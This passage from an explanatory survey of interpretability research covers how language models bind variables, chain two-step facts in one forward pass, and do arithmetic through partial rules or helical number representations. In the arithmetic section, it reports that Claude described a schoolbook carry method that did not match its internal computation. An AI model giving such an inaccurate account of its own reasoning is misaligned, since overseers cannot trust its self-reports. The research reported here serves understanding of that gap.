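Three heads in the first layer again acted as symbol abstraction heads, but the rest of the mechanism was different. At the end of the prompt, the network stored the unfinished example's A word and B word in separate groups of directions within the residual stream. Over the following layers, it rotated these directions if the rule was ABA and left them unchanged if it was ABB, so that the right word ended up in the directions that the output matrix reads. Transformers therefore do not all apply a rule to variables in the same way, even for this simple task.

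Li and Webb tested the networks by changing the role of the third item. They averaged the vectors at that position over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. In a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the first average and added the second. They then counted how often the network gave the answer that ABB would require. This rate depended on several features of the training data:

| What varied in training | Less varied data | More varied data |
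|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Roles a token could have | Always the same one: near 0% | Either one: 98% |

The last row supports the suspicion that apparent rules may depend on familiar content. When every token always had the same role, a network could recognize the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with the others. These networks still answered almost every ordinary test question correctly, so their high scores did not show that they used a different method. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks trained with 100 tokens failed, but networks with a much larger vocabulary passed.

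Some of the networks with small vocabularies first solved the task from simple token statistics and responded to the role swap only after much longer training, a delay like the one in modular addition. A simple feed-forward network without attention developed the same signs of variables when its training data were varied enough. In these experiments, whether those signs appeared depended on the variety of the data rather than the architecture, which fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

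### The critics' reply

Zhang suspects that such circuits are only coordinated pattern matching. One reason Zhang gives is that each token's vector is an average over the many contexts in which the token appears, so it cannot provide a stable symbol for a rule to work on. Zhang also predicts that neat circuits found in networks trained on uniform data would disappear if the training text were more mixed.

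The evidence from language models counts against the strong form of this argument. Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS learned from very mixed text, yet both have variables or roles that experimenters can edit. In Li and Webb's small networks, more variety made the variables more stable, although this was variety within one artificial task. An averaged starting vector is not an obstacle in itself, because a word with many associations can still be a separable filler as long as the network also records its role.

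Zhang's behavioural evidence is harder to dismiss. Models that learn a relation in one direction often cannot state it in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse. The reversal curse concerns facts learned during training, whereas the edits on GPT-OSS concern sentences in the prompt. A model could therefore assign the right roles in a sentence it is processing and still store the fact in a form it can recall in only one direction.

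In the GSM-Symbolic test, which Zhang also cites, adding an irrelevant clause to a math problem lowered accuracy by up to 65%. A model that assigns every quantity the right role could still fail on these problems, because it must also work out which quantities the question requires.

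## Two-step questions answered in a single pass

Answering a question takes more than working out the role of each word. For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't mention spiders or the number eight. A person would identify the animal first and then recall how many legs it has. A language model could take the same two steps in one forward pass, or it could rely on having learned that "eight" tends to appear near "legs" and "webs", without identifying the animal. Both methods give the right answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it uses.

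Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gave an early example. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its model Claude 3.5 Haiku first identified the state, Texas, and then the capital, Austin. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues have since used a new method to test dozens of two-step questions on later Claude models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

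### Turning an internal vector into words

In a method called the logit lens, researchers apply a transformer's output matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, instead of the last one, and see which words score highest. This works well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones, possibly because the network stores the same information along different directions there.

The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference. For a given layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number in the vector at position t would change each number in the final vector, both at that position and at every later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

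J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

To read a vector, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale it and apply the output matrix. The highest-scoring words are those the vector tends to make the model write, immediately or later in the text.

Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text reflects how that text uses a concept. Strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely in the question about webs, but in most other texts it makes the word "spider" more likely, and only this general effect remains after averaging. Including later positions also helps, because an intermediate concept is rarely the next word.

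Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on six sets of problems with known intermediates, and the Jacobian lens found more of the intermediates in every set. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports an outside comparison on Minerva-7B, a much smaller model. The Jacobian lens did better in all four cases where the two lenses disagreed, but four cases are too few for a statistically significant result (p = 0.125).

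The tuned lens, an older alternative to the Jacobian lens, is less useful for finding intermediate steps because it learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. On one question, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were mostly noise until about 38% of the way through the model. From there to about 92%, they often named concepts that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. In the last few layers, they showed the next word. *J-Space* describes a similar sequence in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. After a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" appeared at layer 25.

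### Swapping the spider for an ant

These readings have the same weakness as a probe's, since the model might represent "spider" without using it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues edited the vectors during the run. Each word has its own direction v in the vectors of a given layer, and c measures how much of that direction a vector h contains. They exchanged the amounts for the two animals:

h′ = h + (c_spider − c_ant)(v_ant − v_spider)

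If a vector contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edited vector contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything else stays the same. When the researchers made this swap at every token position, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the intermediate with a random member of the same category. A swap counted as a success if the answer that fitted the new intermediate became the model's top-ranked answer. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A memorized link between "webs" and "eight" would not produce these changes in the answers.

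The swap might instead have worked because the direction for "ant" already contains some of the direction for "6", so that the edit inserted the answer itself. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each edit took effect. If the first edit worked only by inserting the answer, both should take effect at the same depth. The swap of intermediates took effect a median of about 17% earlier, so Sonnet 4.5 seems to use the intermediate before it has worked out the answer.

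In another check, the researchers derived a vector for each intermediate, such as China, without using the lens. They averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied China in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediates. They split the result into a part built from up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens part at its original values.

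The same edit can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answer for the capital from Paris to Beijing, for the language from French to Chinese, and for the continent from Europe to Asia. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that if the model had used a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

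Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the lens had detected little of the original concept, so there was little to swap.

An intermediate result can also be a decision. In one prompt, the model had to choose A or B after reading that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad version. Swapping these words reversed the choice in both versions. The model had to use the reported mood to select a strategy, then combine that strategy with its previous choice to get a letter.

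### 21, then 42, then 49

With arithmetic problems, researchers can follow more than one intermediate result. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing any steps. The correct sequence is 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49.

At the final token, all three numbers were absent from the lens's ranking for roughly the first third of the network, then rose together. They separated at a depth of about 71%. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 reached it about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 reached it only in the last layers. The early rise of all three could mean that the model first estimates the rough size of the result, but the lens cannot confirm this, and it does not show how the model adds 4 and 17.

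The researchers confirmed the order by transferring internal vectors between runs. Transfers affected the result at the same depths where the lens showed each number. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, points out that the same depths appeared with number vectors obtained by simple averaging, without the lens. This makes it harder to dismiss the sequence as an artifact of the lens.

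Sonnet 4.5 could also calculate while writing something unrelated. The researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As it wrote "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither number appeared in the text.

### What the model loses without them

If these representations carry intermediate results, removing them should damage multi-step reasoning more than other abilities. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Sonnet 4.5 by deleting the ten most active lens directions at each token position across a range of layers. They kept any direction whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletion would not simply stop the model from writing the answer.

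With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Other tasks divided as follows:

| Little or no change | Worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions without choices |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarizing a passage |
| Judging whether a review is positive | Completing analogies |
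| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

The most relevant result came from grade-school math problems, where the deletion did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. We would expect this if written steps replace intermediate results that the model otherwise has to hold in its vectors.

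The researchers describe this as a division between automatic and flexible processing, which fits some cases well. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

In another test, the model read text with lines of a fixed width. When it continued the text, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, but no line length appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the first letter of the line length spelled out as a word, numbers appeared. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from F to S, but the same edit did not move the line breaks.

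The boundary is less clear for other tasks. Trivia questions often need only one remembered fact, yet performance fell much more on them than on multiple-choice questions. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot predict which tasks will depend on these representations, so "automatic" is partly a label applied after seeing the results.

### Concepts without a word of their own

The most important limitation of the lens is that it has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it cannot directly represent a concept that takes two or more tokens. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to recognize that they belong together. A single token can also be ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photo", which might indicate a photograph or the beginning of "photoperiodism".

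Some of the swaps may have failed because the model represents the intermediate along a direction that matches no single token, so the edit misses most of it. The problem is worse for numbers, because many models split them into digits and so have no token for 22. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped the first step.

The lens also gives an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indication that the legs belong to the spider or that there are eight of them. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS showed that a model's vectors can contain such roles, but the lens omits them. The researchers also cannot make sense of some readings and do not know whether they are noise or unfamiliar concepts.

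It is also unclear whether the early layers lack intermediates, because they may contain concepts in a form that an average over all the remaining layers cannot translate. The Minerva-7B study gives some reason to suspect this. After a question about the Mona Lisa, the Jacobian lens showed the names of competing painters at 16% of the network's depth, far earlier than the first useful readings in Claude.

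### Tests on open models

Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so outside researchers must test the method on other models. The company did invite outside comments, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, include a replication by Nanda and two junior researchers. (The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain shares selected information among many specialized systems. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether their models have experiences.)

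Nanda considers the evidence for a working memory of intermediate results overwhelming, and says his team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Translation between languages worked as in Claude, but the arithmetic and poetry experiments failed. He thinks his team's errors or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain these failures.

In two-step recall, swapping intermediates did change Qwen's answers, but swapping the answers themselves always worked better. Nanda describes how this could happen without two ordered steps. If asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might derive a direction for French things from "champagne" and, at the same time, a direction for capital cities from "capital". If the vector for Paris is close to the sum of the two, adding them gives the answer without the model having to identify France first.

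Nanda considers this unlikely for Claude, because the intermediate took effect before the answer did. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for the order of steps in factual recall still comes mainly from Anthropic's own models. The arithmetic example is harder to explain as a sum of associations, because 21, 42 and 49 share no general quality that would make them peak in that order.

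An edit also has to be made at the right layer. *MicroLens* (2026) shows this with a simpler task, in which Gemma 3 4B had to give the opposite of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" produced "urban" only in layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the lens decoded both words as formatting. From layer 21 on, information about the original word had already passed to later tokens, so changing it at its own position had no effect. For the pair "comfortable" and "unfold", no layer worked. The lens did not rank "comfortable" among its top five words until layer 23, which was too late for the swap to work.

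### When the first step finishes too late

A model can know both facts needed to answer a two-step question and still fail to combine them. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Hopping Too Late* with 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first step should give John Lennon and the second Yoko Ono. They compared questions that a model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could answer each half separately.

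Their method for reading a vector was to insert it into a different prompt. This prompt lists names with short descriptions (Syria is a country in the Middle East, and so on) and ends with an "x". The researchers replaced the vector at "x" with the one from "Imagine" and let the model continue. If it wrote about John Lennon, they counted the first step as done. They looked for Yoko Ono in the same way at the last word of the question. The table gives the average layer at which each name first appeared:

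| Model | Total layers | First step, right answers | First step, wrong answers | Second step, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model, the intermediate appeared before the answer on average, which supports the idea of two ordered steps. However, the method found the intermediate for only 46 to 75% of the questions that the models answered correctly. For the rest, the method may have missed it, or the model may have reached the answer some other way.

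Biran and colleagues suggest that failures occur when the first step finishes too late. A model stores different facts in different layers. If it identifies John Lennon only after passing the layers that could supply his wife's name, it can no longer retrieve the name from them. The average depths are only modest evidence for this, because the first step came later in wrong answers in just four of the six models, and the difference was never more than three layers.

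A second experiment gave stronger support. The researchers took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue, so that it could use the intervening layers a second time. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. The figure is generous, because an answer counted as corrected if any combination of layers worked, and one can identify the right combination only by knowing the answer. Still, the result shows that many failures were not due to missing knowledge. Some newer models are trained to feed vectors back in this way.

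A few dozen layers are plenty for two steps, so this limit differs from the one in the depth theorems. In factual recall, the second step can succeed only if the layers that remain after the first step contain the fact it needs. The tree-search network didn't have this constraint, because each layer could apply the same operation to edges listed in the prompt.

### Familiar pairs and invented facts

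A model may also answer a question about real people without taking both steps, if its training text connects the start of the question with the answer. For example, "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear together. Biran and colleagues therefore removed questions that a model still answered correctly when either the song or the word "performer" was missing.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues apply a stricter test in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One of their questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly guess the United States because she is American, without working out the year. The researchers exclude any question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text. This can also remove questions that a model would have solved in two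 steps, but success on the remaining questions is better evidence that the model took both steps.

Invented facts give even more control, because models cannot have seen the answers before. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real.

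These results show that models can combine two facts internally even when no training text has combined them, but that learning both facts does not guarantee this ability. One possible reason is that a real fact appears in many contexts during training, so a model may store it in several layers, while it may store an invented fact in only one place. If so, two invented facts would often be stored in layers that are in the wrong order for combining them. This would fit Biran and colleagues' explanation, but the experiments with invented facts do not establish it.

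### How many steps fit into one pass

Nanda estimates that recent models can fit two or three arithmetic steps into one pass. The problem that Opus 4.5 solved had three steps, and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking only in the last layers. A fourth step would have had little room if it also took about eight percentage points of depth. This is only a rough guide, because the lens shows when a result becomes prominent, and the model may have computed it earlier.

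GPT-5.4's seven steps on Xu and colleagues' star-shaped graphs are not directly comparable with results on two-step recall and mixed arithmetic. A graph search repeats one operation, whereas these tasks require a different fact or operation at each step, and the model must have learned it in layers after those that produce the previous result.

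## Ordinary arithmetic by many partial rules

Research suggests that language models often have no general rule for a single calculation, such as the 4 + 17 in Opus 4.5's three-step problem, and instead combine many partial rules that each cover only some pairs of numbers. Critics who think language models only fit patterns would expect this, and it is some of the best evidence for their view from studies of models' internals.

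### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models, mainly the 32-layer Llama3-8B. Each prompt had four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =", and used numbers up to 300. Llama has a single token for each of these numbers, so it does not receive the digits separately.

To find the components that matter, the researchers replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from a different prompt. They measured how much probability shifted from the right answer to the other prompt's answer. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. The feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network then produce the answer. A probe can read it at the final position from layer 16 on.

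These blocks consist of units called neurons. When a neuron responds to an input, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, which can raise the scores of certain tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama3-8B to calculate correctly, although each operation used a partly different set. The researchers recorded how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and found several kinds of rule:

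- **Range:** one of the numbers, or the result, lies between two values, such as 150 and 180.
- **Remainder:** a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- **Digits:** a number or the result has a certain digit in a certain place.
- **Equality:** the two numbers are the same, which in subtraction raises the score of 0.

Division had one more kind of rule, in which a neuron raised the scores of a few unrelated results. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the pairs that the neuron should respond to most. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule. The list of possible rules was long, which made matches easier to find, so the classification needs support from other tests.

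### Adding 187 and 76

Four of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe for addition should respond to 187 + 76. One, in layer 16, responds to numbers below 100, such as 76. Another, in layer 17, responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, such as 187. Neurons like these mostly pass information to later layers and do not favour particular answers.

The other two neurons are in the last layer, and neither identifies the answer alone. The first responds to sums from about 240 to 300 and most strongly raises the scores of numbers in the 250s. The second responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place, and 263 is among the ten numbers whose scores it raises most.

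A simplified count shows how such rules can combine. Suppose three rules each give one point to every number that fits them, and the third rule is that the sum ends in 3:

| Candidate | From 240 to 270 | Tens digit 6 | Last digit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 253 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 263 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 264 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The right answer wins although every rule also supports wrong ones. The real network adds up many more contributions of unequal strength.

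To test whether the model depends on these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many problems because several rules support each answer. Switching off neurons for all the rules that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

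Llama3-8B's mistakes also fit the view that it does arithmetic with many partial rules. It got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right, whereas we would not expect a single exact rule to fail on some pairs of numbers. Slightly more neurons had rules that applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together those neurons added less to the right answer's score. A neuron might respond to most even numbers, for example, but miss 226. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that neural networks could have gaps of this kind.

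The researchers also checked whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. They examined Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from different stages of training. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic already used the same kind of rules to calculate. By contrast, the small network that learned modular addition first memorised answers and later replaced them with a general method.

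### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to a different conclusion. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and the closely related Llama3.1-8B. In GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 360, they found waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Below 100, the vectors also move steadily in one direction as the number grows.

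They therefore described the vector for a number a as a fixed matrix times a list of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With only one value of T, the points would lie on a helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase. The wave with T = 10 depends only on the last digit, and the wave with T = 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. The steady part gives the size of the number.

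To test whether GPT-J uses this helical structure, the researchers gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the helix formula's vector for the right number. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21. Using the model's own vector for the right number raised it by 8.34, and using a general-purpose summary with as many dimensions as the formula raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

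Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models then add by the Clock algorithm, the angle-summing method from the work on modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both helices to the final position. The feed-forward blocks of layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks convert this into scores. At some layers, the nine-part formula for the sum restored the model's answers better than a 27-dimensional summary of the vectors there. The tests give more evidence about what the feed-forward blocks receive and produce than about how they compute one from the other.

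The helix does not account for all arithmetic. It did worse than the general-purpose summary when the model had to divide by 5 and drop the remainder, multiply by 1.5, or solve x − a = 0.

### Rough size and last digit

In a third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, answers 36 + 59. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the neurons with a larger set of units called features, which are easier to interpret, and traces which features influence which.

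The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at the same time. On the first, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the second, features for a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9 lead to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together, these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

Neither path has to work out the carry. If the last digit is right, the rough estimate only needs to be less than 5 away from the true sum, because all other numbers with that last digit are at least 10 away from the true sum. For a true sum of 95, an estimate of 89 would give the wrong answer, 85, because 85 is the closest number to 89 that ends in 5.

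When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the same features had produced the answer in that conversation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but has to learn to calculate without such a guide. Zhang's critique predicts this kind of split between describing a procedure and carrying it out, although here the answer is correct. Whether the answer is right or wrong, a model's description of its method is poor evidence about what it does internally.

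The feature for a 6 and a 9 covers only one pair of last digits, but it responds wherever the model is adding such numbers, even if the text contains no addition sign. In one example, a list of scientific references gives the volume number of the journal *Polymer*, 36, just before the year. Volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959, so the year is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers that end in 9, the model wrote 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

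These features can also supply an intermediate result. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9, but other features detect the multiplication and lead the model to write 27. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes.

### One method or many

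*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts research on this question into an algorithmic and a heuristic camp, though the two overlap more than their names suggest. In each of the three accounts, the model uses information about rough size and about remainders or last digits, and many small contributions add up to give the right answer the highest score.

Part of the disagreement concerns the level of description. The rule that a neuron responds when the sum ends in 3 describes when it responds, but not how it gets the last digit. A neuron that reads the wave with T = 10 from a helix for the sum would respond this way, and Nikankin and colleagues' classification would list it as a digit rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark also report that helices describe the inputs to individual neurons well.

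Researchers still disagree about what connects the rules. If the model computes one helix for every sum, the same operation covers all pairs of numbers, but if the rules are independent, training could have produced some and not others. Nikankin and colleagues accept waves as one of several components of addition, and their account also covers operations for which the helix works less well.

The models' accuracy fits neither account perfectly. GPT-J solved 80.5% of additions with numbers below 100, which is low for a uniform method unless that method is noisy. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, with numbers up to 300, GPT-J solved 23%, and Pythia-6.9B fell from 77.2% to 30%. Different prompts may explain some of the drop. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's vectors change abruptly at 100, so a method that works on two-digit numbers may not carry over to larger ones.

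A system can be reliable even if it consists of many partial rules. For example, 100 rules that each identify a block of ten numbers and 10 rules that each identify a last digit are together enough to identify every number from 0 to 999 exactly. The system has structure, because the same digit rules work in every block. However, it can't cover numbers above 999 without new rules, and doubling the range doubles the number of blocks. Column addition needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, however long the numbers are.

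The results from Llama3-8B are therefore evidence against the model using a general procedure for addition, but they do not show that it has only memorised answers. The results may also depend on how the model receives numbers. Nikankin and colleagues point out that column methods require separate digits, so models with one token per digit might calculate differently.

### Matching fragments of multiplications

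Multiplying long numbers is a harder test, because there are too many cases to memorize. Critics have also cited it as evidence against transformer reasoning. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) reported that ChatGPT and GPT-4 solved only 55% and 59%, respectively, of multiplications of two three-digit numbers.

They represented each calculation as a graph of elementary steps. To work out 7 × 49, for example, a person multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 and adds 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. The first few steps also occur in 7 × 89, so a model could have been trained on part of a calculation without being trained on the whole problem.

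The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications with their answers. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step did not change this pattern. They also continued training well past the point where accuracy stopped improving, but saw no late jump like the one in modular addition. Such a jump could still appear with longer training, since the model went through the data only 60 times, far less often than the modular network.

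Two results led Dziri and colleagues to conclude that the models match fragments of calculations seen in training. First, fragments of the problems a model solved had appeared in the training data more often than fragments of the problems it got wrong. Second, when a model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a problem size left out of training, 82.3% of its correct answers came after written steps that contained at least one mistake. Those answers cannot have come from the written steps alone, and the researchers suspect that the model had memorized some of the products during its original training.

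The first result is only a correlation, and a learner with a genuine method might also make fewer mistakes on steps it had practised more often. The researchers could not examine the method directly because they had no access to the models' internal vectors. They also argued from theory that errors must build up over long calculations, but that is a separate question. Their experiments are still good evidence that those models had not learned a procedure that extends to longer numbers, but they do not show whether a transformer could learn one.

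### Why the middle digits are hard to learn

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared a network that failed to learn multiplication with one that succeeded. Both had two layers with four attention heads each and trained on the same 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on problems and answers, the failing network got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a 12-layer network did no better.

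Lack of depth is not the obstacle here, because multiplication lies in TC0. The difficulty comes from how many digits affect each part of the answer. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them a_i and b_j. For each place k there is a running total, which consists of the products that belong in that place plus the carry from the place before:

T_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + ⌊T_{k−1}/10⌋

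The last digit of T_k is the digit to write. For 12 × 34, this gives:

| Place | Products | Carry in | Running total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The answer is 408. When multiplying two four-digit numbers, the digit in place 3 depends directly on four products of digits and, through the carry, on six more.

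Bai and colleagues had the networks write the answer from right to left. Under ordinary training, a network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the digit in place 2. It never learned the four digits in between. When the researchers changed single digits in the factors, the network's scores for the middle digits did not change as they should have. The network had learned a partial solution that ignores some of the necessary products, and small adjustments to its weights did not move it away from that solution.

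The researchers first trained the successful network with written steps, including partial products and running sums. They then gradually removed these steps, as Xu and colleagues did for graph search, cutting eight more tokens from the beginning on each pass through the data. By the end, the network solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps. This training method is called implicit chain of thought.

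In this network, the first layer's heads pick out pairs of digits and store information about each pair at various positions in the text. The second layer's heads then collect the pairs needed for the next digit of the answer. For place 2, for example, they read the pair a_2 and b_0 from the position of b_0, and two more pairs from the position of b_2. A probe could read the running total much more accurately from this network than from the one with ordinary training.

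The network also represents the ten digits with waves of period 2, 5 and 10. In three dimensions, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another, parallel to it. The three periods are among the four that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in language models, even though this network was trained only on multiplication.

If ordinary training fails because the network doesn't discover the running total, then training it to predict that total should be enough. Bai and colleagues added a small readout to two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the total, T_k, alongside the usual training on answers. The same two-layer architecture then reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written steps, which is strong evidence that the failure came from training. However, the remedy is specific to multiplication and works only because the researchers already knew which intermediate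 result the network needed.

Their claim that size does not help is less well supported. They cite an earlier study in which a model with two billion parameters levelled off at 95%, compared with 1% for their own networks.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of learning multiplication to the way people write numbers. If the products of all pairs of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters can learn the procedure. This shows that the difficulty is not inherent in multiplication, but it does not help a language model that receives numbers as a line of text.

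Different training can also help when a model writes out its steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), only some of the training examples, such as 10% or 25%, included worked steps. After ordinary training, models that always chose the most likely token got almost nothing right. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, then raised accuracy to as high as 100%.

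### Recent models without written steps

Large models have improved since 2023 at multiplying without written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most of the models it examines solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, but that five-digit ones are too hard for even frontier models. It therefore uses four-digit problems to compare the models.

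On these problems, meaningless filler tokens raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5. Filler gives a model more positions to compute in but no more serial depth, so part of the difficulty seems to come from having too few positions. Chatbots also normally write a product from left to right, so they must work out the effect of every carry before writing the first digit. Bai and colleagues' network wrote the easiest digits first, so its success with two layers does not show how many layers a chatbot would need.

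## Tower of Hanoi and other long procedures written out

A chatbot can write out the steps of a multiplication instead of doing it in a single pass. The theorems on chain of thought show that written steps greatly extend what a transformer can compute, but they don't show that a trained model will follow a procedure for hundreds of steps without a mistake. The best-known test of this uses the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle.

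### The puzzle and its 2ⁿ − 1 moves

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move them to the third peg. The player moves one disk at a time, always from the top of a peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can move to the third peg only when all the others are on the middle peg. The player must therefore move n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest one, and then move the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

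M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

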